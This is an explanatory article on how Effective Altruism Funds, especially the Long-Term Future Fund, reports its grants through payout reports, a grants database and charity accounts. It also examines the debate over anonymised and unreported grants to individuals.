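# How Effective Altruism Funds reports its grants: payout reports, the grants database and private grants

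## What EA Funds is and what it publishes

Effective Altruism Funds (EA Funds) collects donations into several funds, each devoted to one cause, and distributes the money as grants. It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how money and working time can do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs events, courses and other programmes for the movement, founded EA Funds in 2017, spun it off in 2020 and took it back in 2025. Each fund has its own fund managers, who evaluate applications and recommend grants. One of the funds, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), made grants from 2017 until it closed in 2026. It mostly supported AI safety, which is work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm.

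### How a pooled fund works

When CEA opened the funds to donors, Vaughan (2017) compared them to mutual funds in *EA Funds beta launch*. A donor picks a cause, makes a single payment and can split it among several funds. Each fund pools money from many donors, and a manager who knows the field looks for places to spend it. Vaughan justified this as a division of labour. Giving well means deciding which problem matters most, which kind of work makes progress on it, which organisations do that work best, and which of those have a funding gap that nobody else will fill. The first decision depends heavily on the donor's own values, but the others take time and up-to-date knowledge of other funders' plans, so a donor may sensibly leave them to someone else.

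In return, donors give up control over their money. Under the 2017 rules, a donation became the property of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the fund manager could only advise on its use, and CEA's trustees had to approve each grant before it was paid. Vaughan warned that the arrangement required trust in CEA and listed situations it had probably not planned for, including a fund manager resigning or leaving money unspent at the end of a term. The procedure has changed little since. According to CEA's 2025 announcement, *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, fund managers still recommend grants and staff still check them for legal compliance. CEA also committed in the announcement to spending each fund's donations only on that fund's grants.

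Donors to EA Funds learn which projects their money supported only after the fund managers have chosen them. Someone giving to a single charity can read about its programmes first, but a donation to a pooled fund may go to projects whose founders have not yet applied. Vaughan advised prospective donors to look at each fund manager's past grants and the reasoning behind them, and there is little else for them to look at. A fund's published record therefore matters both to people who have already given and want to know where the money went, and to people deciding whether to trust the same managers with more.

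The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) proposed four funds with three managers, all employees of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, or Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. Nick Beckstead ran both the long-run future fund and the movement-building fund. By April 2026, when EA Funds published an update on its plans, the four funds were the Animal Welfare Fund (AWF), the Global Health and Development Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the LTFF. The Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) has since replaced the LTFF. The AWF is a useful comparison for studying the LTFF's reporting because the two funds shared a legal host and a website but had different managers. The AWF also had a full-time chair, while the LTFF relied on part-time grantmakers.

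### Who has been legally responsible for the money

For some years, "CEA" was the name of both a charity and a project within it. The project ran conferences and, at first, EA Funds. The charity took the name Effective Ventures in 2022, and Effective Ventures' *EV's Structure and Charitable Status* describes two legal entities under that name, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) and Effective Ventures Foundation USA, Inc. The British charity was at first the sole member of the American one, which is roughly like being its owner. That ended in December 2022, according to the British charity's accounts for the year to June 2025 (Effective Ventures, 2025, charity number 1149828).

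The management of EA Funds has changed more often than its legal ownership. In December 2020, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reported that EA Funds now ran independently of CEA's executive director, though CEA still gave it operational support and the same board still oversaw it. The two projects planned to reunite and leave Effective Ventures together on 1 July 2025. They reunited that day, but the departure was delayed. In its February 2026 progress report, *Building sustainable momentum*, CEA said it was still a project of Effective Ventures and hoped to become independent in early to mid-2026.

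By August 2026 a new American charity, Centre for Effective Altruism, Inc., was receiving donations. *Transformative AI Fund*, a page on the giving platform Every.org, names it as the host of the successor fund. Another page on the platform, *Effective Ventures Foundation USA Inc*, directs CEA's supporters to the new charity and describes the separation as still under way. The two charities now called Effective Ventures were therefore legally responsible for the LTFF for nearly all of its existence, and their filed accounts are a good place to start when comparing accounts with published grants. The British charity's number is a safer search term than the name "Centre for Effective Altruism", which has referred to a project, an older charity and a newer one.

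### Small grants to individuals

The LTFF specialised in early, small and speculative projects. Anyone could apply without an introduction, and the fund supported individuals as well as organisations. When EA Funds announced the LTFF's successor, it counted more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant was a little under $43,000, but individual grants could range from a few months of one person's living costs to the budget of a young organisation. EA Funds also reported in 2023 that it had moved more than $35 million in the previous year, but that figure covered all four of its funds.

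Many larger funders do not make grants of this size, because a $25,000 application can take nearly as much checking as one for $250,000. EA Funds argues that such a grant can decide whether a pilot project happens. The work can also be legally awkward. Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF at the end, wrote in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that most of its grants fell comfortably within what CEA could do, but a meaningful share of those Parikh was most excited about did not. These included grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and to work close to policy advocacy, and many of them took disproportionate time.

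Grants to individuals also raise a privacy problem that grants to large charities mostly avoid. A large charity already publishes its leadership and accounts, and a $50,000 grant is one item in a budget that pays many salaries. Suppose the LTFF instead gave $50,000 to someone leaving a job to retrain as an AI safety researcher. If the fund published the person's name, the amount and the purpose, any future employer could see roughly what they had been living on and that they had wanted to change careers. If the fund manager also published candid reasons for the grant, including doubts about the person, a search for their name could turn up that appraisal years later.

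Donors, by contrast, have an interest in disclosure, and it is strongest for the same grants. An individual files no public accounts and has no board or annual report, so if the fund does not disclose the grant, there may be no other record of it. Names also help outsiders notice conflicts of interest. AI safety is a small field, and a reader who replied to Parikh's announcement expected many recipients of the LTFF's remaining money to be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating it. The reader thought this was inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. But outsiders can hardly recognise it in a particular case unless they know who received the grant.

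### The payout report and the grants database

The team that launched EA Funds in 2017 told donors to expect written grant reports and an up-to-date grant history. EA Funds has kept the two separate, with public payout reports that explain the reasons for grants and a public database for looking grants up.

A payout report lists a fund's grants over a stated period, usually in a table, and gives reasons for some of them. A write-up is the passage explaining why the fund made a particular grant. Payout reports appear on the EA Funds website and on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, so that readers can question the fund managers in the comments. Some are long. The LTFF's May 2021 report, listed in the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Funds*, takes an estimated 57 minutes to read. Donors need payout reports to understand how the managers think and to judge whether to give the fund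 more money.

EA Funds' *Grants Database* is a searchable, downloadable list of past grants on its website. In April 2026 it held 1,591 entries across all the funds, dated from 2017 to 2025. Researchers can use it to find out whether a certain person received a grant, how large the grant was, or how a fund's spending changed from year to year. It lists the amounts and purposes of grants, but not the fund manager's reasons for approving them or the alternatives the same money might have funded.

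EA Funds deliberately leaves some information out of both its payout reports and its grants database, because grantees have been able to opt out of public reporting since November 2021. It can leave a grantee out in two ways, which give donors different amounts of information.

- An **anonymised grant** is one that the fund lists publicly with its amount and purpose but without the grantee's name.
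- An **unreported grant** is one that the fund leaves out of the public list at the grantee's request. It is visible, if at all, only in totals.

If a fund anonymises a $30,000 grant for six months of research, a donor can still judge whether the work sounds worth the money, but not whether the recipient was well suited to do it. The donor can judge neither if the fund leaves the grant unreported, and may not even know the grant exists.

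### The closure of the LTFF and the launch of the TAIF

On 11 August 2026, EA Funds announced the end of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the start of the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) in two posts, one by Parikh and one by Lowe Lundin, the new fund's head. EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) gives 8:58 UTC as the time of both posts.

When CEA and EA Funds announced their merger in April 2025, they said they would consider renaming any fund whose staff changed sharply, and that the LTFF was the most likely to be renamed. In early 2026 the plan was still to hire a full-time leader who would relaunch the fund with a new strategy and, by default, a new name. The existing managers instead decided to step back and close the fund. Parikh gave several reasons and described them as personal. Other funders had set up large AI safety programmes since 2017, the managers had other projects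 that seemed more valuable, and legal difficulties with unusual grants had begun to affect which applications Parikh would consider.

The LTFF's name was retired so that donors would not read its record as the TAIF's. Parikh thought that record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so a new team using the old name would have started with a reputation, good or bad, that it had not earned. The new name lets Lundin build a separate record. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities and assesses the evaluators and funds it recommends, has taken much the same view. It had relied on the LTFF since evaluating it in 2023, but its page on the successor, *Transformative AI Fund*, does not apply that evaluation's conclusion to the new fund, because the managers are new and the remit is slightly different. Giving What We Can expects to evaluate the TAIF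 in early 2027.

This seems right, although the new fund has some continuity with the old one. Parikh advises it, and it has the same host and covers many of the same areas. The old write-ups are still good evidence about what small AI safety grants look like and what can go wrong with them, but much weaker evidence about how Lundin will choose grants. For now, a prospective donor to the TAIF has little information beyond its plans.

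The LTFF also left money unspent, which Vaughan had foreseen could happen to a fund. About $0.9 million goes to the TAIF as a seed grant. The outgoing managers keep control of the other three-quarters, about $2.8 million, and intend to distribute most of it through Lightcone Commons, a platform for several funders that Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, recently started. Parikh does not state in the post where these grants will be published, so donors whose money was still unspent in August 2026 may have to look outside EA Funds' records to find out what it funded.

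The TAIF has kept the LTFF's niche. According to EA Funds, its grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000 and can go to individuals, so it has the same privacy problem. Lundin's launch post describes the fund as transparent by default. It will list public grants in the existing database and publish regular reports, quarterly at first, with write-ups of a representative selection of grants. If the fund and a grantee agree that the work should stay private, the fund will leave the grant out of the database but count it in the reports' totals, which makes it an unreported grant in the sense defined above.

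### Three decisions for a grantmaker

A fund like this has to decide how much to say about each grant. A line in a database takes little effort to write, but it lets a donor do little more than find the grant. A full write-up lets the donor test the fund manager's reasoning, but it takes time that could go to evaluating applications, and when the grantee is one person, it reveals more about that person's life.

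The fund also has to decide which grantees' details to withhold from publication, and whether to leave out only the name or the whole entry. The grantee knows best what harm publicity could do, but donors lose out if the fund agrees to withhold too much.

EA Funds also has to decide when to publish its grants. The reporting lag is the time between awarding a grant and publishing it. Donors were already complaining in 2018 that they got too little timely information. A long lag is especially harmful in a pooled fund, because people keep giving based on grants that may be a year or two old.

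## Tracing a grant through the public records

A donor can check a single grant by looking it up in the grants database, reading what the fund managers wrote about it in a payout report, and then looking for the payment in the accounts of the charity that held the money. Figures for the same fund often differ between the three records, mostly because the records count different things.

### The database entry

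Visitors can sort and filter the EA Funds database by fund, funding date, amount or grantee. They can also download it as a CSV file, which opens in any spreadsheet program. The web page is fine for finding one name, but the download is better for adding up a year's grants or finding every grantee who received more than one.

Each entry is short. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $121,575 from the LTFF in the third quarter of 2023. The entry gives the purpose in 20 words, as a year's salary to make videos and podcasts and build a community for newcomers, but does not include what Miles went on to produce. The database also leaves out rejected applications, so a donor cannot tell how selective a fund was or how close a grant came to rejection.

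EA Funds describes the entries in its grants database as grants it has recommended, and a grantee may spend less than the amount listed. Gabriel Mukobi, for example, received $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford, but he graduated early and did not need all of it, according to the LTFF's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues.

In December 2023 a newcomer to effective altruism charted the grants in the database by fund and year and shared the code. The charts showed the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund making many small grants, while the Global Health and Development Fund made a few very large ones. They also appeared to show that the global health fund had granted $4.8 million in 2022 and nothing in 2023. After EA Funds updated the database, those figures rose to about $11 million and $3.4 million. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that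 a fund made no grant, especially for recent years, and anyone publishing totals should say when they downloaded the data.

*EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) announced a separate website that combines the published grants of several large funders. The site makes it quicker to find out who else has funded a project. But a script copies the data, and early users found that the smallest grants looked like copying errors and that some recent grants from another funder were missing. Foerster fixed both problems, but important figures are still worth confirming with the original funder.

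Other users wanted to know what the grants had achieved. Nicolae (2024), in *Review of Past Grants*, looked up old projects in the database, including a video game that had received $100,000, and complained that EA Funds published payout reports but no reports on outcomes. In a reply there, one commenter told donors who wanted analysis as rigorous as GiveWell's not to give to the LTFF, because such analysis does not exist for work on the long-term future. That is a fair warning about estimates of impact, but whether a grantee finished the project is a simpler question, which a fund could often answer by emailing the grantee.

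Many LTFF grantees have little presence online, which makes it hard for donors to check results themselves. When a search finds nothing, the grantee may have produced nothing, or may have produced work without posting it.

### The payout report

The LTFF's payout reports have changed a good deal. In April 2019 the LTFF's managers explained a round of grants worth $923,150. The manager most excited about each grant usually wrote the explanation, and its length depended partly on who had time. Some explanations were two or three sentences long, while others discussed the manager's doubts at length. One grant went to a doctoral student studying how to limit an AI system's side effects. The manager who recommended it admitted thinking this research was unlikely to make much progress on the core problems, but had relied on other researchers who were more hopeful.

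Few funders publish anything so frank, but some of the reasoning in the same report was thin. Three independent researchers received grants for almost the same reasons: their research directions looked promising, and the manager learned a lot from talking to them. A donor who didn't know the manager had little way to judge those reasons.

After another round, Oliver Habryka told readers that the managers had not had time for write-ups as detailed as before, and he published a list with short explanations instead.

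For the report covering the period to March 2024, Zhang wrote up seven grants and listed the rest in a table with the grantee, amount, purpose and award date. Zhang and colleagues chose the seven because they were interesting and covered a wide range of the fund's activities, which makes them a poor guide to the average grant. The purposes in the table usually came from the grantees' own applications, with occasional edits, so donors mostly see how applicants described their work.

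The write-up on Miles adds several details missing from the database entry. It divides the money into a $71,000 stipend and about $50,000 for contractors and other expenses. Zhang thought the videos had reached more people than almost any other technical work on AI safety, but doubted that the other projects were as valuable. Zhang also noted that Miles had released no videos for about a year before a recent long one. Some of the seven write-ups also cover outcomes. For example, a $1,500 grant for computing time had led to a published paper.

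Zhang often explained colleagues' decisions, and each grant's main evaluator checked the text. This has drawbacks, although donors can still learn when experts disagree. In a write-up on research into the inner workings of language models, Zhang praised the results highly, then added that a senior researcher who had read a draft strongly disagreed and that Zhang lacked the expertise to settle the matter.

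### One contested grant

Another of the seven write-ups is about Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a nonprofit that maintains websites and other online services for people interested in AI safety. The LTFF gave it $99,330 for a year. About two-thirds was for stipends for the equivalent of 1.25 full-time staff, and the rest was for software and other expenses. AED had built, taken over or helped to run about 15 projects, including a map of the field and a site answering common questions.

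The main evaluator strongly supported the grant. Two other managers examined it in detail and were not convinced that it met the fund's minimum standard. In the grant's favour, the websites helped newcomers find their way around the field, and AED's work had proved surprisingly popular. Habryka was not especially enthusiastic about any single project, but he had heard of many people who had benefited from AED's help. He believed that good infrastructure work often has scattered benefits that are hard to document. For instance, an AED member had helped moderate Miles's online community.

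Some managers feared that AED was trying to do too much. They also questioned the quality of its output, and worried that people who first learned about AI safety through its websites might think less of the field.

The managers put the grant to a vote and it passed. Zhang explained that the LTFF tends to fund a project when one manager is very excited and the others are more neutral. The fund looks for a few large successes, and Zhang expects it to find more of them by backing projects that one manager strongly favors than by backing projects that everyone mildly favors.

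A donor using only the database could learn that AED received $99,330 for digital infrastructure. The write-up shows that the managers disagreed, and that much of the case for the grant rested on one manager's impression of AED's past usefulness. It also gives a rule under which one enthusiast can outweigh two sceptics, and a donor who rejects that rule has a good reason to give elsewhere. But Zhang does not report how the managers voted, or what AED would have to achieve for them to consider the grant a success.

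The bar for grants also rose at the end of 2022, when funding for this kind of work fell, and peaked around September 2023 as the LTFF ran short of cash. By the time of the report, it had returned to roughly its early 2023 level. Two similar grants in the database may therefore have had to meet quite different standards. The managers had also published descriptions of hypothetical grants they would narrowly reject, which are the closest a donor can come to seeing rejected applications.

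Write-ups like this take a lot of a small team's time. One LTFF report covered 327 grantees. If each write-up took two hours of managers' time, including the main evaluator's review, explaining every grant this way would have taken about 650 hours, or 16 full working weeks, and two hours may well be too low. The actual report had about 13,000 words, an average of 40 per grantee. As a compromise, some donors have asked for a few paragraphs to a page on more of the grants, or a few reviews of how past grants turned out. Starting with the largest grants seems sensible, since a write-up of a $100,000 grant probably takes less than ten times as long as one of a $10,000 grant.

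### When a report's own figures differ

Payout reports can contain more than one total for the same period. *Animal Welfare Fund* (Sarek, Dullaghan and colleagues, 2026) covers the AWF's grants from July to December 2025 and lists 11 grants that the fund had disbursed, totalling $944,428. An automatically generated summary below the report lists $2.48 million approved across 21 grants.

These two figures need not conflict, because a fund approves a grant when it decides to make it and disburses it when it pays out the money. Still, they differ by ten grants and about $1.5 million. The Animal Welfare Fund (AWF) mentions in the report that it recommends some opportunities to other funders and shares the cost of others, but it does not reconcile the totals. A donor who wants to know what the AWF paid out can use the $944,428 figure. The report also gives an annual figure of 54 grants worth $5.39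 million, but those are grants the fund recommended, so subtracting one total from the other would be a mistake.

A smaller discrepancy concerns Star Farm Pakistan, a company working to establish a supply chain for cage-free eggs. Its grant is listed as $47,000 in the text and $27,000 in the table. The table adds up to $944,428 only with the lower figure, so Sarek and colleagues evidently used $27,000 for the total disbursed. They do not explain the $47,000 figure, which could be an error or refer to something else. A donor who needs to know would have to ask the fund.

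### The statutory accounts

Charity accounts provide a check independent of the fund managers because an outside auditor examines them, but they give much less detail about small grants. The British charity Effective Ventures reported grants of £13,436,151 in its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for the year to June 2025. That total covers the whole charity, including projects such as the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. EA Funds and Giving What We Can together accounted for £9,654,875. The nearest figure for EA Funds alone is the £2,579,974 spent from its grantmaking fund, which the accounts do not divide among the LTFF, the AWF and the other funds.

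Individual grantees cannot be traced through Effective Ventures' accounts, which report £756,219 in grants to 224 individuals without naming them or linking them to particular projects. The average was about £3,400 per person. At the average LTFF grant of about $43,000, the money would have covered only about two dozen people, so most of the 224 must have received far less.

Organisations are easier to find, though a single line of £1,168,525 for grants under £100,000 covers many of the smaller ones. Some grants below that cut-off still have their own line, such as £11,842 to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

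Some grants can be matched across the records. The database lists an AWF grant of $87,500 to Equalia, an animal welfare organisation, in the third quarter of 2023. The accounts show £71,819 for Equalia in the year to June 2024. The two amounts are equal at about $1.22 to the pound, close to the exchange rate in autumn 2023, so they are probably the same grant.

The accounts can also show returned grant money, which a list of awards would miss. In the year to June 2024, the company Conjecture returned £12,129 left over from a workshop grant. The University of Cambridge returned £41,349 because Effective Ventures had mistakenly paid a grant in pounds instead of dollars. The accounts do not show which project made either grant.

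Dates cause further mismatches. The British charity's financial year ends in June, and it records a grant once it has given the recipient a valid expectation of receiving it, which may be before it pays any money. The AWF's $137,000 grant to Crustacean Compassion, awarded in September 2025, falls outside these accounts.

The American charity may also have made the payment. US charities file a public tax return, Form 990, which must name American organisations that received more than $5,000. For individuals, it gives only the number of recipients and the total for each type of grant. For recipients abroad, it generally gives the region but not the name. The return can therefore help confirm a grant to a US nonprofit, but not a stipend for an independent researcher.

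A donor may need to search for the organisation that handled the money as well as the grantee. AED's grant went through Ashgro Inc., its fiscal sponsor, which receives and administers funds for other projects, so the payment would probably appear under Ashgro's name. Adding the British and American totals could also count some money twice, because the British charity granted £1.75 million to its American counterpart in the year to June 2025.

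### Outside evaluation

Even together, these records show little of how a fund makes decisions from day to day. A former LTFF manager acknowledged in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the wider community had fairly little insight into its operations. An outside evaluator can ask for internal records and question the managers.

Giving What We Can evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in 2023. Its researchers requested information, identified the questions most likely to affect their decision, and sent the fund further questions. According to *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the LTFF had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money. The researchers recommended it and gave it half the budget of their own fund for reducing global catastrophic risks. But they thought it should respond to applicants faster and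 record more and better reasoning for its grants. They attributed both problems mainly to a large rise in applications, which the managers had struggled to handle.

The second criticism matters to readers of payout reports because a later write-up had to depend partly on memory if the managers had not recorded a full case for the grant when they made it.

The recommendation was also weaker than it might sound. Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated, including planning and correspondence. Its researchers had limited expertise in the field and limited access to information, partly because the LTFF had not planned for this kind of scrutiny. Giving What We Can and EA Funds also shared a legal host. A main reason for the recommendation was that the researchers knew of no clearly better option for donors interested in these risks. They did not establish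 that the LTFF's past grants had succeeded.

*Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) compared the LTFF with a similar fund run by Longview Philanthropy. Longview made fewer and larger grants and could spend longer investigating and explaining each one. Townsend saw more room for improvement in the LTFF's processes. The LTFF published less information overall but was more even-handed about its grants, while Longview's public reports left out the case against a grant. Townsend's own organisation, Giving What We Can, had written those reports. He could not determine which fund made better use of an extra dollar.

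Giving What We Can (2025) covered only two evaluators in its 2025 round, both in global health and wellbeing, and named the LTFF among its next priorities for re-evaluation. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* reports that Giving What We Can was still relying on the 2023 report and planned new evaluations of catastrophic risk funds for 2026. By November of that year, three months after the LTFF closed, it still cited only the 2023 evaluation, so the second assessment apparently never took place.

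## Deciding which grants may be anonymous or unreported

Donors can trace a grant only if the fund publishes it. Until late 2020, the LTFF had never made an anonymous grant. A year later, EA Funds was letting any grantee ask that their grant not be reported publicly.

### The opt-out policy of November 2021

The Long-Term Future Fund made its first anonymous grant in its November 2020 round, when it gave up to $40,000 to a doctoral student working on AI safety. The student's university salary was low enough to interfere with research (the student could not afford a new laptop, for instance), and the student strongly preferred not to have a personalised report. The managers published the amount, the purpose and their reasons, but not the student's name.

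The managers also took precautions, because anonymous grants make it harder for donors to hold a fund to account. Every manager agreed to the grant and none had a conflict of interest. They asked Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with no role at the fund, to review it. Shah thought it clearly worth funding, though the student might leave safety work after graduating. The managers then asked readers whether to make more grants like this. In the meantime, they told applicants who disliked publicity to apply anyway, since the fund could refer them to private donors who publish no reports.

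The exception became a general policy in November 2021, when abergal and Jonas_ (2021) announced it in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*. (The first is Asya Bergal, who then chaired the LTFF.) The terms depended on the applicant:

- **Individuals and new organisations** could decline a public report, and this would very rarely affect their chance of funding. EA Funds promised to contact anyone for whom it would make a substantial difference.
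- **Established organisations** could also decline, but their chance might fall slightly. They could instead ask EA Funds to leave individuals' names out of a public report.

If the managers were uncomfortable making a private grant with EA Funds money, they might ask to forward the application to private donors or other large funders. The announcement did not include the precautions of 2020, such as a unanimous vote or an outside review. EA Funds told applicants that they only had to select an option on the application form to opt out.

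### Why grantees might want privacy

Bergal defended the change in the comments under the announcement, arguing that funding more people was worth the loss of transparency. Several people had told the managers that they were not applying because they did not want a public report. Some might worry about future job prospects, and others might not want it widely known that they needed money for mental health support. Bergal wanted the LTFF to become a good default source of money for individuals and new organisations, which it could not be if public reports kept some of them from applying.

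The size of this benefit is hard to estimate. "Several people" is not many, but most people deterred by publicity would never have contacted the fund, so they would not be in that count. The argument is also strongest for individuals, whom the LTFF most wanted to reach, because they have the most to lose from a public record.

A few projects also handle dangerous information. A researcher looking for weaknesses in biological security, for example, may not want to advertise the work to people who could exploit those weaknesses. Leaving out the researcher's name may not be enough, because the purpose of the grant is itself sensitive. An anonymised grant would protect most people with career or health worries, unless their field is so small that the grant's purpose identifies them.

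### How much money was private

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the 16 months from January 2022 and counts 52 grantees who had asked for no public report. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covers the next 11 months and also counts anonymised grants.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All grants paid out | 327 | 141 |
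| Total paid out | $12.16 million | $5,363,105 |
| Unreported grants | 52 | 13 |
| Value of unreported grants | $1.41 million (11.6%) | $529,819 (9.9%) |
| Anonymised grants | no total in the summary | 25 |
| Value of anonymised grants | no total in the summary | $790,251 (14.7%) |

In the second period, about a quarter of the money went to recipients whose names donors could not see. Donors could still read what roughly three-fifths of that money was for.

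Unreported grants became rarer but larger. They averaged about $27,000 in the first period, when the average LTFF grant was about $37,000. In the second period they averaged about $41,000, slightly more than the average LTFF grant. There were only 13 of them, so one or two big grants could account for the change.

The individual anonymised grants do not add up to the stated total. Zhang and colleagues listed 24 in the table and wrote up one more, which matches their count of 25, but the amounts come to $1,008,613, about $218,000 more than they reported. The difference may be money the fund had awarded but not yet paid out. That would fit the period as a whole, for which the managers recommended $6.29 million in grants and paid out $5.36 million.

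Of the 25 anonymous grants, 15 were for less than $30,000, and the median was $17,000. But the largest grant in the table, $275,000 for a platform for studying the inner workings of language models, was also anonymous. That grant, one of $127,000 for biosecurity work and one of $115,000 towards a master's degree made up about half of the anonymised money.

### The critics' objections and the replies

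Some donors feared favouritism. One commenter called the fund a black box and said that, for all donors knew, the managers could be giving money to charities run by their friends. A member of the EA Funds team replied that the vast majority of projects did not opt out, and that the charity's trustees oversaw large grants. The first point is fair, but the trustees' oversight is less reassuring because most private grants were small, and trustees who look mainly at large grants would miss them.

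Another commenter wrote that "Don't you trust me?" is what a con man asks. The comment hurt one of the fund managers, who replied that nobody in that position could disprove the accusation without sophisticated audits. The manager argued that charities normally deal with the risk of fraud through accountants, auditors and the law, and that EA Funds already published far more than most institutions. That is a reasonable answer about theft, since an auditor can check that a payment reached a real recipient. But auditors don't usually check whether the recipient was a friend of the person who recommended the grant, or whether the project was any good.

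The argument resumed in November 2022 after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism. A commenter asked whether EA Funds had reconsidered how much trust it could expect from the public. The collapse made requests for trust harder to accept from any organisation close to the movement, though it was not evidence of wrongdoing at EA Funds.

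Donors also could not check whether they agreed with the private grants. Devon Fritz doubted that paying for individuals' mental health support was among the best ways to improve the long-term future, and would have been less likely to support a fund that funded it. If the LTFF left all such grants unreported, Fritz would never find out. In April 2022 another reader asked what would convince donors that their money was not disappearing into "mysterious black holes".

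Caleb Parikh, who had just become interim head of EA Funds, replied, "We refer private grants to private funders." Parikh said this meant donors could be sure their own money was not paying for projects they could hardly see. That would have answered most of the objection, but the later reports contradict it. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the LTFF referred only two grants to other funders, worth $501,000, and did not report 52 of its own grantees. In the next period, it referred "at least 2" and did not report 13 of its own grants.

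Some of the 52 grants may date from before Parikh's comment, but the 13 that followed do not. The comment also went further than the 2021 policy, under which managers would forward an application only if they were uncomfortable funding it privately themselves. Parikh was new to the job and may have misunderstood the practice. Still, a donor who relied on the comment in 2022 was misinformed about where the money could go, and the correct figures did not come out until the following year.

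Parikh also described EA Funds as mostly for donors who are happy to rely on the fund managers' judgement, and conceded that serving grantees well might mean serving donors less well. Robert Jones objected that Giving What We Can was recommending such funds to "most people", with four of EA Funds' funds at the top of its list of eight. Most people cannot judge whether a particular fund manager deserves their trust. Jones added that none of the funds warned donors about unreported grants in the section of its page on reasons not to donate.

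Linchuan Zhang agreed that there seemed to be a mismatch in communication, but thought the AWF and the global health fund were easier for outsiders to understand than the LTFF. In April 2024 another reader noted that Giving What We Can still presented the funds the same way. I think this objection is the hardest to answer. A fund can reasonably ask for a lot of trust if it tells donors that it is asking for it before they give.

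The recommendation lasted until the LTFF ended. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* presents the TAIF as an option for donors who want to look into a fund themselves, but does not recommend it. On the TAIF's page, EA Funds gives doubts about the importance or dangers of AI as a reason not to donate, but still does not warn about private grants.

### Zhang's doubts in 2024

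By 2024 Zhang, one of the policy's defenders, was less sure of it. In the payout report, Zhang explained a $17,000 anonymised grant for research on the security of new biotechnology, having been its main evaluator. Zhang had asked an academic in the field for frank feedback, then checked the academic's reasoning with a biosecurity researcher outside academia. Both were positive. Zhang thought the grant might have been the LTFF's best in biosecurity that year, but saw real risks in the work and was uncomfortable with having relied so much on the two advisers.

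In the same write-up, Zhang admitted to turning slightly against anonymous grants. They were meant for cases involving sensitive personal circumstances or, less often, dangerous information. Zhang suspected that some grantees now asked for anonymity just because having a public funding source can be annoying. Zhang found each of these requests understandable but thought that together they left everyone worse informed. Another fund manager who read a draft disagreed with this change of mind, but Zhang did not report the colleague's reasons.

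The published purposes give Zhang some support. None of the 25 mentions a grantee's health, and only four concern biosecurity or health security. Most are for ordinary research, study or travel. This is weak evidence, because a career worry would not appear in a one-line purpose, and people with the most sensitive reasons probably chose to go unreported.

Two of the grants show how secrecy can affect people other than donors. One grantee received $59,223 to expand a YouTube channel that explains AI to the general public, and another received $20,000 partly to advise on the regulation of advanced AI. Viewers and policymakers might well want to know who was paying. The grantees may have told them, but nobody could have found this out from the LTFF's list.

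### Possible compromises

Fritz suggested publishing totals by type of grant, such as $100,000 in a quarter for individuals' mental health. Bergal liked the idea and guessed that most grantees would agree to it, but wanted them to be able to opt out of even a very broad category. Fritz could have seen from the totals whether the fund supported work he doubted, without the fund identifying any grantees. Totals would not reveal favouritism, and the fund would need to merge any category with only one grant into another.

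In January 2025 a reader complained that one of the Animal Welfare Fund's reports included a large grant with no public details. The fund's *January to March 2025* (2025) then introduced a new format for describing private grants anonymously.

A fund could also offer less privacy for larger grants. The 2023–24 list suggests this would work well. If the LTFF had required names for grants of $100,000 or more, it would have identified three of the 25 anonymised grantees, who received about half of the anonymised money. The other 22 could have stayed anonymous. The fund would still need an exception for dangerous work, which might cover the $127,000 biosecurity grant. It could send such cases to an outside reviewer, as it did in 2020. Large organisations have less privacy to lose because the British charity's accounts already name many of them.

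A funder can also report grants only to its donors. Longview Philanthropy does this for its private funds, which are for people giving more than $100,000, and says this lets the funds support riskier or confidential projects. One of them supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* offers the fund's first report on that spending to people considering a donation of more than $100,000.

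Longview's public fund, which is now closing, raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025 and required every grantee to have a convincing public case for its work. Longview thus did not use small donors' money for its confidential projects, whereas the LTFF funded everything from one pool. The LTFF could not easily have copied the private reports. If a $10 donation were enough to see the list of private grantees, the list would not stay private for long. If the minimum were high, only wealthy donors would learn how the fund had spent money that small donors had also given.

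### Would earmarking help?

One commenter asked EA Funds to let donors fund only publicly reported projects. The EA Funds team member who replied expected this to change nothing, because the fund would use other donors' money for the private grants. The team member was willing to request the feature if more donors wanted it, though it would add some administrative work.

Suppose a fund spends $100, including $10 on private grants, and donors then earmark $80 of the $100 for public grants. The fund can still pay for the private grants from the $20 that remains unrestricted, so it can make the same grants as before. The only difference is that private grants now use half of the unrestricted money instead of a tenth.

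The earmark changes the fund's spending only if the unrestricted share is smaller than the share the managers want to spend privately. If private grants take 10%, donors would have to earmark more than 90% to have any effect. The threshold is also about 90% for the unreported grants of 2023–24. It would fall to about 75% if donors wanted to exclude anonymised grants too.

The LTFF was unlikely to reach either figure while it depended on large donors such as Open Philanthropy, which provided about 45% of its funding in 2022. If Open Philanthropy had left its money unrestricted, every other donor could have chosen the earmark without preventing any of the LTFF's private grants.

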